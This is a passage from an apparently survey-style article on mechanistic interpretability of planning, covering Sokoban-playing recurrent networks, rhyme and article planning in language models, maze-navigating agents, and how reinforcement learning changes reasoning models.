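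That comparison is easy to win, because the contents of one square give almost no information about where a box will go. When both kinds of probe could read a 3-by-3 patch, the scores of the raw-board probes rose to about 0.4, while the scores of the network probes improved only slightly. The network had evidently brought information from elsewhere on the board into its representation of each square.

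Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of upcoming moves. They trained larger probes, with 10,240 weights, to read a whole layer and predict the agent's move one to ten steps ahead. These did only slightly better than probes trained on the raw board. The network therefore seems to store its plan as a map marked with directions, and the agent works out the order of its moves as it goes.

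### How the arrows change

Reading the arrows after every tick shows the plan forming. Some paths grow forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several grow at once. In one level, the arrows first show a box going down a short corridor, where it would block the agent's way to another box. A few ticks later, they show a longer route for it instead. In another level, the arrows for two boxes first point to the same target. One of the boxes can reach only that target, and the arrows for the other box soon switch to a different target.

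Bush and colleagues interpret these corrections as the network evaluating its plans. They chose the examples by hand, from levels they had designed to make the arrows easy to follow, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence that plans exist. They tested the process more systematically with levels in which a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, with a second box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target is tempting but seals the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three extra steps of standing still to do as well when it was 14 squares long. One would expect this if a path has to extend backward from the far end before it can change the first move.

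The arrows and the benefit from extra time also appeared together in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps, up to 50 million, and trained new probes on each copy. Copies with more readable arrows also solved more additional levels when given time to think. Many things improve early in training, so this correlation alone is weak evidence, but it fits the corridor results.

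A DRC network can even give itself extra time to think. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, noticed that their agent sometimes walked in circles, often at the start of a level. Its plan changed 60% faster while it circled than at other times. Someone who saw only the moves might have attributed the circling to poor training.

### Redirecting the agent

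To test whether the arrows affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues reused the probes' weights. If w_k are the 32 weights that detect "push right", then adding them to the numbers at a square should make the network represent "push right" there:

g′ = g + w_k

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one. They added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short path and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The agent then took the long path and solved the level in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they had altered. A second set of 200 levels offered a short and a long route for a box, and the success rate was 56% in the first layer, 73% in the second and 81% in the third. When they read the arrows again after the change, they often found a new connected path along the longer route,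 so the network had built the rest of the plan around the alteration.

Random vectors of about the same size also sent the agent the long way in roughly 30% of attempts and redirected boxes in 4% to 32%. Some of the effect is therefore disruption, especially for boxes in the first layer. Another experiment by Bush and colleagues makes disruption a less likely explanation. They took 200 corridor levels that the agent never solved without extra time and added a single arrow, such as one for the agent stepping into the corridor. The agent then solved levels that it otherwise failed. In the second layer, agent arrows worked well, but box arrows did no better than random vectors. Box arrows worked much better than agent arrows in the third layer.

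On ordinary difficult levels, the arrows were harder to control. Taufeeque and colleagues developed a more precise way of setting them and found that changing a box's arrow changed the box's movement as intended in 49% of attempts. The network often did not make a push that would have trapped the box. The success rate was 82.5% when they counted an attempt as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked, excluding obvious traps. The corresponding rates for the agent's own arrows were only 7% and 21%. The agent's route seems to follow mostly from the plans for the boxes. When the researchers stopped intervening, the network usually switched to a better plan.

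### How the network draws a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then found that the probes were unnecessary. They inspected all 96 channels of a DRC network and saw that many of them map planned moves in a single direction. For example, a high value at a square in a "push down" channel means that the agent will push a box down from there. They identified 59 of these "path channels", of which 20 track boxes, 10 track the agent and 29 combine several directions. Some cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover the moves after that, so the network can plan to push one box right from a square and, much later, another box down from the same square.

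The arrows spread through kernels, the small grids of weights that a layer applies at every square. One kernel raises a square's "push down" value if the square above has a high one, which extends a path forward. Another raises it if the square below has a high one, which extends a path backward. The kernels that let a path turn are weaker, so paths usually continue straight. Since a push down moves a box to the square below, these weights contain part of a model of the game, although nobody designed one.

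A small board shows how the pieces work together. Its columns are A to C, and its rows are 1 to 3 from top to bottom. The box is at A1, the target is at C3, and a wall fills B2. Open floor surrounds these nine squares, so the agent can always get behind the box. The two shortest routes for the box are down the left side and then right, or right along the top and then down. The table simplifies the real network to one channel per direction.

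| Stage | Active squares in the "push down" channel | Active squares in the "push right" channel |
|---|---|---|
| The network marks pushes next to the box and target | A1, C2 | A1, B3 |
| The kernels extend each path by one square | A1, A2, C1, C2 | A1, B1, A3, B3 |
| One direction wins at A1 | A1, A2 | A3, B3 |

In the first stage, the arrows at A1 lead away from the box, and those at C2 and B3 lead into the target. "Push down" then spreads forward from A1 to A2 and backward from C2 to C1, while "push right" spreads forward from A1 to B1 and backward from B3 to A3. Both routes are now complete, and the box's square has two arrows. Channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square, so only the strongest survives. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, "down" reinforces itself slightly more than "right", which breaks the tie, and the other route fades.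 The agent's channels copy the box's path one square higher, because the agent has to stand above the box to push it down. Another group of channels then picks out the arrow on the agent's square, which becomes the next move.

Now suppose there is also a wall at A3. The path still grows down from A1 to A2, but the wall square gets a negative value. The backward kernel spreads this value as it would a positive one, first to A2 and then to A1. This weakens "push down" at A1, so "push right" becomes the stronger move and the box goes along the top.

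Taufeeque and colleagues tested both of these steps. On a board with two equally good routes, they removed the weights through which "down" and "right" inhibit each other, and both routes stayed active. On a larger board, where the network ran into a dead end before finding the right path, they made the negative values at the wall positive. The network then stopped backtracking and drew a path straight through the wall. They repeated this change in 512 levels, at moments when the network was about to drop part of a plan. The change kept the neighbouring arrow active in 85% of cases in the long-term channels but only 49% in the short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

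They also used their account of the mechanism to repair a failure. The network had trained on small boards, and on much larger ones its paths faded before reaching their destination. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the state by 1.2 let it solve a maze-like level on a 40-by-40 board. Larger factors sometimes helped but could also make the arrows chaotic. The researchers had worked out the kernels on ordinary levels, so their ability to predict a repair like this is good evidence for the account.

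### A planner, or a network that plans

The arrows are clearly a causal variable. Probes can read them, editing them alters the agent's route as expected, and these effects also appear on new levels. It is less clear whether the arrows belong to a separable planner.

The most direct evidence comes from an ablation in which Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier and let them recompute what they could from a single view of the board. The share of levels the network solved fell by 58%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10%. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also ablated random sets of 37 path channels, which reduced the share by 41%. The path channels therefore matter more to solving levels than the others do, but the experiment didn't test whether the network could still do other things, such as recognise walls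 and boxes or avoid impossible moves.

It isn't obvious how much of the network does anything other than plan. Path channels make up about three-fifths of its channels and occur in all three layers. The rest mostly track the next move, mark where the targets are, or do nothing that the researchers could interpret. Because the planner takes up most of the network, DRC looks more like a whole network specialised for planning, with a fairly clear division of labour inside it, than a system with a replaceable part like ReWOO's Planner.

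This division doesn't match CoALA's separate steps of proposing, evaluating and selecting very well. In DRC, the same kernels propose a path by extending it and evaluate it by spreading the negative values that delete it. Selecting is easier to separate. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the inhibition between directions, the network still represented both routes but couldn't select one. This is close to a selective removal, although they showed it on only one specially built board.

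Researchers also differ over whether "search" is the right word. Bush and colleagues compare the process to a search from both ends at once. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reserved the word for a process that generates several plans, predicts the value of each and picks the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that DRC doesn't do this, because they found no value attached to whole plans. Their later work suggests that the arrows' strengths partly serve the same purpose, since stronger paths prevail over weaker ones.

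DRC usually takes the shorter of two routes, although no quantity in its path channels represents length. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly drawn paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each lacking its last two squares. The network chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the longer path and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter. The network takes whichever path connects first or arrives with stronger values, and in normal play short paths usually connect first. Its preference for short routes is useful for prediction, but describing it as a comparison of lengths could be misleading.

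Taufeeque and colleagues also list behaviour they can't explain. The agent sometimes stops moving one box to move another, then returns to the first. A small change to an obstacle, or moving the agent by one square, can also change which plan the agent follows.

The basic design seems stable, since four more networks that started from different random weights developed similar path channels and extension kernels. This is encouraging given the thousands of interpretations of the XOR network, but all five Sokoban networks had the same architecture.

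### How much the board layout helped

That architecture made the plan much easier to find. Each position in a DRC layer corresponds to a square on the board, up to a shift of a square or two, so a researcher can display a channel as a picture. A kernel that connects neighbouring positions is also a natural way to represent a move to a neighbouring square. The designers built in this correspondence, but the network learned the arrows and the rules for extending and deleting them during training.

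Finding the arrows still depended on probing for the right concepts. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave AI research systems a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it forms internal plans. They withheld the results of the original study, on which Chung had also worked, and blocked access to the web. Their own system recovered 76% of the study's findings on average, but it missed that the network plans from both ends. Competing systems recovered 6% to 19%, apparently because they early on chose unsuitable concepts to probe for. The language models in these systems may have seen the original study during training, which makes the successes weaker evidence than the failures.

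Some evidence suggests the finding isn't limited to DRC. Bush and colleagues found similar arrows in a ResNet, a network with 24 blocks of layers and no state that carries over between moves. Its arrows for boxes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, as if the network were using depth in place of time. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) supports this reading, since its recurrent Sokoban networks did best with two to four layers, while those without recurrence benefited from more. However, the ResNet also keeps a map of the board in every layer, so this result doesn't show what would happen without one.

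When Bush and colleagues trained a DRC network on a version of Pac-Man, they found little sign of the agent's arrows as defined for Sokoban. A concept limited to the next 16 moves worked better, but they couldn't tell whether the network stored directions across neighbouring positions or only marked the squares the agent would visit. They concluded that their concepts were probably just correlates of whatever the network used.

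The foraging agents in Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, have no such map. They live in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares where they must find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. An agent sees only the 9-by-11 area around it, and its memory is a single list of 512 numbers with no built-in connection to places. Even so, successful agents first explore in widening loops and later return to good feeding sites by direct routes. They tend to choose sites where they have met fewer predators and seen more cows, which they eat.

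Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained linear decoders on the 512 numbers and could estimate an agent's position up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future. The units that carried past and future positions only partly overlapped, and the difference grew with the distance in time, which might suggest separate parts for memory and planning. But without an extra training objective that rewarded the network for reporting its current position, the decoders did no better than chance and the agents performed worse in large landscapes. The training objective had to supply some of the map that the DRC architecture provides.

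A decodable future position is also weaker evidence of planning than an arrow in Sokoban. An agent with regular habits, such as returning to its starting point from time to time, is partly predictable from its current position, whether or not it represents a destination. Simmons-Edler and colleagues did not overwrite a future position to see whether the agent would go somewhere else. Their results could therefore reflect a plan that guides the agent, or a good sense of location combined with learned habits.

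## Planning ahead in language models: rhymes and grammar

In Sokoban, researchers knew where to look for a plan because the network kept a map of the board. Text has no board, so to find plans in a language model, researchers need tasks whose goal they can identify in advance. Rhyming couplets work because anyone who has read the first line knows roughly what sound the second will end on, but the words just before the rhyme don't determine that sound.

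### A rabbit at the line break

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." A model that writes one token at a time could produce this line in two ways. It could write anything that makes sense and look for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it could choose "rabbit" early and write a line that leads there. The researchers couldn't tell from the line alone which method the model had used, so they had to look inside it.

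They used transcoders, auxiliary networks that reproduce the output of a model's MLP blocks with a very large number of units, only a few of them active at once. Each unit, or feature, ideally responds to one concept, which makes features easier to interpret than neurons. At the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, dropping the comparison with a starving animal.

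The researchers also inserted words that the model had no reason to plan. They added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the next line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases. One poem whose first line ended in "light" continued with "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme but makes sense with the new word. In the carrot example, the same kind of change had an effect only at the line break.

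These features do well on the alteration test. Maar, Paperno and colleagues credit this work as the first on implicit planning in poetry in *What's the Plan?* (2026), but they note that it rests on a few persuasive examples from a closed model, which outsiders cannot re-examine. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The transcoder may have missed such features in the other poems, or Haiku may not always plan.

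### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Planning can also extend just one word ahead. If someone asks Claude what to call a person who studies the stars, it answers "An astronomer". To choose "An" over "A", it needs some information about the next word. In a discussion of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the work on Haiku, one of the researchers called this "very, very small scale planning".

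Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used this kind of grammar to measure planning in open models. They study *latent* planning, which takes place in a model's activations, as opposed to plans that a model writes out in its reasoning text. In their definition, a model plans for a word if it has an internal representation of that word that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to write the word later on.
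- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

The first condition excludes cases where a future word is merely predictable. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can predict the numbers far ahead, but the model doesn't need to plan them. The second condition excludes cases where the model represents a future word but doesn't choose earlier words to fit it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may prevent it from writing "Austin". But "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so this is not backward planning.

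The main test had 458 descriptions, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", of which 105 required "an". It covered five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (weights). The two smallest always chose "a", the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and the other two fell in between. In a companion task about counting animals, the small models worked out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so their failures were not due to a lack of knowledge.

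In the largest model, features related to accounting were active on the word "is", and these activated other features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen set the accounting features to zero in cases the model had got right, and "an" became less likely. When they multiplied such features by five in cases where models had failed, "an" became much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting random features did not help. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a". English uses "a" far more often, so the model can default to it except when "an" is required.

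These results have two less interesting possible explanations. The vector for "accountant" might happen to resemble the vector for "an" and so promote "an" directly. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by freezing all the other features while they changed the planning features. The effect became much weaker, so most of it must pass through intermediate steps. Alternatively, the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word. This is less plausible in the counting task, where the model has to choose "is" before the number 1, and the same interventions worked there too.

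The mechanism extends to some other languages. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for a planned noun with those for another, the measure word changed as expected in up to 52% of cases, although they had only ten sentences. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, they found few planning features, and intervening on them had little effect.

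### Rhymes that arrive late

The Qwen-3 models mostly did not plan for "rabbit", even when they planned for "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% with a perfect rhyme, or about 80% counting near rhymes such as "craze" and "page".

In one example, the model followed the first line "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. About halfway through, features that detect the approaching end of a line of verse became active. These caused attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and carry forward features for the "-ayed" sound, which then made "laid" more likely.

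Hanna and Ameisen tested this account by changing the features at each step. When they boosted the "near end of line" features early in the second line, all but the smallest model produced the rhyme more than two words too early. When they suppressed these features, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had previously completed correctly. The text still read fluently, which is some evidence that the suppression selectively removed rhyming, but they judged fluency only by reading the outputs and did not test other abilities.

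Hanna and Ameisen then looked for the two kinds of planning. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme and boosted those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so they met the first condition. The rest of the line also changed, but not necessarily to prepare for the new rhyme. To test this, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the altered lines and had the model complete each while they steered it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often in both, so the altered lines were apparently no better suited to it.

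The researchers did find some planning over a few words. In a minority of couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they activated such features during ordinary stories, the model sometimes produced a fitting phrase, such as "had a recurring dream". However, at most 10% of the outputs contained the feature's word, made sense and adapted the preceding words to it.

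### Readable in many models, used in one

The Qwen3 models seem to retrieve the rhyme late, whereas Haiku prepares it at the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families to see how common each pattern is. They distinguish places where a probe can read the coming rhyme especially well from places where changing the activations changes the rhyme.

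Linear probes were trained on 1,000 couplets to predict the word that would end the second line. In the largest model of each of the three families, a probe at the line break did clearly better than one at the first word of the second line, although that word is closer to the rhyme. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. In ordinary prose, probes trained to predict eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The line break therefore holds unusual information about the rhyme, and on this evidence alone, all three large models appear to plan there.

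Activation patching gave a different result. One pair of prompts was "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". Ma and Rui copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run at a single position and layer, then checked whether the second line rhymed with "fear". A successful patch produced "and hoped that someone would appear".

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word of the first line worked well in the early layers but stopped working around layer 30 of 62. Patching the line break began to work at about the same depth, and at layer 33 it switched the rhyme in 63% of attempts. The rhyme information had moved from the word to the line break, where the model used it. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer. Patching it at all layers at once switched the rhyme in only 1% and 2% of attempts, respectively,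 compared with 67% in Gemma-3-27B. Patching the last word still worked in all three models.

Ma and Rui also identified attention heads in Gemma that carry the rhyme from the last word of a line to the line break. They selected the five heads that attended most strongly from the line break to the last word. To isolate this route, they ran the "fright" prompt with only the last word's activations taken from the "fear" run, and recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break. They then inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal "fright" run. This switched the rhyme in 57% of attempts, about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break. Random sets of heads had no effect.

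These numbers are rough because they come from only five pairs of prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the 63% figure runs from 48% to 78%. A second method, which used many more prompts, gave similar results for the three large models, so the difference between them is probably real. It is less clear whether Gemma normally depends on the line break. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the line break in the same model, it still rhymed well. It also rhymed well when they blocked attention to the last word instead, but blocking both spoiled the rhymes. The model seems able to get the information it needs to rhyme from either position.

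The failures in Qwen and Llama may have a simple explanation. An attention head may copy the sound of "fright" to the line break because the word is nearby and relevant, even if nothing later uses the copy. Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap in prose. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced an animal, and trained probes to predict the animal from the activations at the end of the prompt. The probes did fairly well for some models, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama-3-8B. But when the researchers copied all the activations at that position from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time. One sentence introduced "a small, curious fox", and those adjectives would have suited most animals.

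### One model or twenty-three?

Maar and colleagues reached a much more positive conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and described implicit planning as a universal mechanism. Their method, called steering, adds a vector to the activations at one position. To turn a rhyme in "-ick" into one in "-ain", they averaged the activations over 85 first lines of each kind and took the difference:

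v = 1.5 × (mean for "-ain" lines − mean for "-ick" lines)

Given a prompt ending in "reddish brick", the model Gemma2 9B continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When it was steered toward a different rhyme, its line ended in "sun and rain". Nearly all the models, when steered, produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. For example, a model would see only "And stood for years, enduring every", without the word "brick" that the missing word was meant to rhyme with. All 23 models still chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words in the second line had been chosen to lead up to it. The result also held for lines written under steering.

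Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, used another standard for planning. They looked for a feature that promotes a future word. Suppressing that feature had to remove the future word and also change both the next word and at least one word in between. They gave Haiku's carrot line to the small model Gemma-2-2B, which produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No features met the standard. Those that promoted "habit" had an effect only at the last word, so the model had apparently improvised.

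| Study | Evidence required for planning in couplets | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Changing rhyme features switches the rhyme, and the new line suits the new rhyme better than the old line does | Larger Qwen-3 models met the first requirement but not clearly the second |
| Ma and Rui | Patching the line break switches the rhyme | Gemma-3-27B only |
| Maar and colleagues | Steering at the most effective position switches the rhyme, and the second line favours its rhyme even without the first | All 23 models |
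| Nainani and colleagues | Suppressing a feature for the rhyming word removes it and changes earlier words | Not in Gemma-2-2B, tested on the carrot line |

Much of the disagreement comes from where the researchers intervened. Maar and colleagues used whichever position worked best, and intervening at the last word of the first line worked in every model. At the line break, they found a pronounced effect only in Gemma3 27B and in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Ma and Rui also found that patching the last word worked in most models, so the two sets of measurements agree quite well.

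However, an effect from intervening at the last word is weaker evidence of planning. A model that improvises also needs the sound of the first line's last word, so making "brick" look like a word ending in "-ain" should change that model's rhyme too. An effect at the line break is more informative because that token doesn't contain the sound, so the model must have moved it there. Even then, the model may have stored only a sound without choosing a word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "night" and "light", which share a rhyme, they could change a word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Haiku's "rabbit" features are more specific than most of what researchers have found in open models.

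The tests for backward planning also differ in difficulty. Maar and colleagues tested whether a line makes its rhyme more likely than chance, and a few words at the end can be enough to pass. For example, "sun and" strongly suggests "rain", however the line began. This fits the short phrases that Hanna and Ameisen found. It also fits the result that in Gemma2 9B, the two attention heads that carry the rhyme mostly affect the text towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen's test is stricter, but it may miss weak preparation, because they were already pushing the model towards the new rhyme when they compared the lines. They also selected rhyme features with a rule they knew would miss some.

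A similar difference explains the results on grammar. Maar and colleagues steered models between answers such as "elephant" and "whale" and found that the share of "an" and "a" shifted in the right direction in all 23 models. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a model reliably chose the right article, which is a harder test. The two studies also used different questions, and Maar and colleagues always showed the model one example with each article.

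Maar and colleagues' best evidence that a model plans an answer comes from a single counting question. In the question, four of seven keys were lost, and the model had to complete "Now there". Steering Gemma3 27B towards the answer "1" made it write "is" in 93% of attempts and "1" in 58%. When the researchers typed "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never answered "1", so steering must have changed the planned number as well as the verb. On most questions of this kind, though, steering rarely changed the number.

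None of these studies found a general planner. In Gemma2 9B, the heads that carry rhymes contribute little to answering questions, and a different head matters more for that task. Hanna and Ameisen also found separate mechanisms for articles and couplets, and concluded that models acquire planning abilities piecemeal, starting with those that most improve their predictions. Many of these representations pass the alteration test for a real part but do badly on the reuse test.

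### From a planned word to a plan of action

Programming is closer to what agents do. Nainani and colleagues applied their criteria to 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B could solve. In one, the program had to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. Before the model wrote "digits", a feature promoted "sort", the operation the model would apply next. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model wrote a different program that never sorted the digits and failed its tests. The model improvised on other tasks, and sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next within a task.

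Some examples are less convincing. In a task about a mathematical formula, the earliest "planning" feature was in the first layer, on the word "find" in the instructions, and it promoted the digit 2. The model seems unlikely to have chosen a formula by then. Suppressing the feature made the model use a different method, but that may show only that the original method depended on the feature in some way.

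In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for plans in a model while it was acting. Their agent, the open model GPT-OSS-20B, saw a maze as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal, reasoning in writing before it moved. The researchers recorded activations just before and just after this reasoning, and trained a small transformer to predict the agent's next ten moves from them. The transformer predicted all ten at once so that it could not work out later moves from its earlier guesses.

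Reasoning seems to make the agent's next move easier to decode from its activations, but the rest of the route harder. After the reasoning, the decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before. Longer plans were much harder to decode. The best decoder got the first five moves right in only 7.3% of cases, using activations from before the reasoning. Random guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time, but that rate is easy to beat because an agent crossing a maze often repeats a move.

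Arghal and colleagues also reconstructed the agent's internal map of the maze. About 58% of its wrong moves would have been right if the reconstructed map had been accurate. This is evidence that the map is a real representation, but many of these moves could match the map by coincidence, since the agent has only four possible moves and two are often equally good. The map was also much easier to read with a flexible probe than with a linear one, so the probe may have computed part of the map itself.

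The causal evidence is weak. The researchers replaced the agent's activations with ones from mazes in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the agent's moves only when they replaced every layer at once, either on the tokens that depict the maze or on the token just before the move. The first is almost the same as giving the agent a different maze, and the second is almost the same as choosing its move. Changing a single layer at the positions where they had trained their probes did not affect the moves. As with rhymes in Qwen and Llama, the information was readable, but nobody has shown that the agent uses it there. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) goes further on one kind of action, the decision to call a tool, by suppressing and injecting the signal for it.

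Even a clear "rabbit" feature in an agent would be much less than a plan for a task. In the question about the two Speakers, for instance, each search for an age depends on an earlier search for a name. A planned word is a destination without such steps or dependencies. The arrows in the Sokoban network are closer to a task plan because they mark out a route.

The models in the rhyme and grammar experiments were also not acting as agents, and the open ones had at most 70 billion parameters. Planning generally increased with size, so larger models may well plan further ahead. Training may matter too. During pretraining, a model predicts each word of an existing text, so if it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the text still continues with "an". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining therefore does little to encourage planning. Reinforcement learning may encourage it more, because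 a model has to continue from its own mistakes, but they did not test this.

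## What reinforcement learning changes inside a reasoning model

If reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, findings about ordinary language models should largely hold for trained agents. If it builds new mechanisms, researchers would have to redo much of that work. Most of the evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out long solutions to maths problems before answering. Developers start with a base model, which has only learned to predict text. They then train it with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, or distillation, which trains it to imitate a stronger model's solutions, or both.

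### Borrowing a reasoning model's timing

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. They recorded a reasoning model's activations as it wrote solutions, then used a small separate network to sort the sentences into 5 to 15 categories meant to capture operations such as checking a result, backtracking or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a steering vector that pushes the base model to write that kind of step.

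The combined system runs both models on the same text. If they agree on the next token, the system writes it. If they disagree, the system uses the reasoning model's activations to identify which category of step is due, then adds the matching vector to the base model before it chooses the token. The reasoning model therefore determines when to add a vector and which one to add, but the base model still chooses every token.

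On MATH500, a set of competition problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved 61%, its counterpart trained by reinforcement learning solved 96%, and the combined system solved 82%, closing about 60% of the gap between the two models. With a distilled model of the same size, the system closed only 15% of the gap. Averaged over three sets of maths problems, it closed about 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for the four distilled ones. For the models trained by reinforcement learning, it steered only about 5% to 12% of the tokens.

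Venhoff and colleagues also removed parts of the system for two of the models trained by reinforcement learning. Choosing the category at random cut the recovered share from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Random vectors made the base model perform worse than it did without steering. The improvement therefore depends on the kind of step and doesn't come from just any disturbance to the model.

They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while distillation also teaches new ones. The claim that the model already knows the steps is well supported. But the experiment shows little about how a model determines when to use them, because a complete reasoning model runs alongside and flags every disagreement. Determining when to set a subgoal or check a result is much of what people expect of a planner, and the mechanism behind it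 could be a simple rule or something new and complicated. The claim about distillation is less certain, since the vectors for distilled models may just have been poor. A ninth model, trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning, behaved like the distilled ones, with about 20% recovered. Findings on a base model may therefore carry over less well to agents trained in both ways.

### Old signals with new effects

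A model backtracks when it writes something like "Wait" and tries another approach. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origins of this behavior in Llama-3.1-8B and a distilled reasoning model made from it. They ran both models on the same written solutions and computed a steering vector for each model from its activations about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracks. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 means identical directions).

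Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model made it write "Wait" and "Hmm" much more often. Adding either that vector or the reasoning model's own vector to the base model had no such effect. So the base model already contained the signal, and training seems to have connected it to a new response. The vector didn't directly favour the word "wait", which suggests it represents something earlier in the process that leads to the word.

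The signal is only part of the mechanism, since it was also active in many places where the model didn't backtrack, and some backtracks happened without it. Ward and colleagues studied a single distilled model, so their result fits Venhoff and colleagues' account of distillation but is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed the same features through 13 copies of a small model saved during reinforcement learning. The features that grew most were those marking line breaks, new steps, arithmetic operators and mathematical notation. Adding these features to the original model raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5% to 19%, about the same as in the trained model. The share of correct answers in any format changed much less, so the short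 training had mostly taught the model to present its answers properly.

Longer training did more, raising the share of correct answers in any format from 30% to 41% after another 2,000 steps. Du and colleagues also found a small set of arithmetic features that the model needed for maths, but adding them constantly to the base model recovered little of the improvement. This fits the idea that timing matters, since Venhoff and colleagues' vectors worked when their timing came from a reasoning model.

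### Small changes throughout the weights

A planner added by reinforcement learning might show up as a block of altered weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had stayed the same. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, 86% were unchanged. Training models to imitate examples left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

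The altered weights were spread about evenly over nearly all layers and weight matrices. The changes were also nearly full-rank, so they can't be reduced to a few directions in each matrix. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training from the start and let only these weights change, they got almost the same model.

Some of the "unchanged" weights had changed slightly. Models often store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits, so rounding erases very small changes. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) traces much of the effect to this rounding and to the small update sizes that keep reinforcement learning stable. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a measure designed for the format and still found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after imitation.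 *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the unchanged share falls as training continues.

Reinforcement learning thus does seem to differ from imitation, but we can infer little about mechanisms from that difference. Small changes in many places could connect existing parts in a new way, as Ward and colleagues' result suggests, or create a new mechanism spread across the layers.

### Problems the base model never solved

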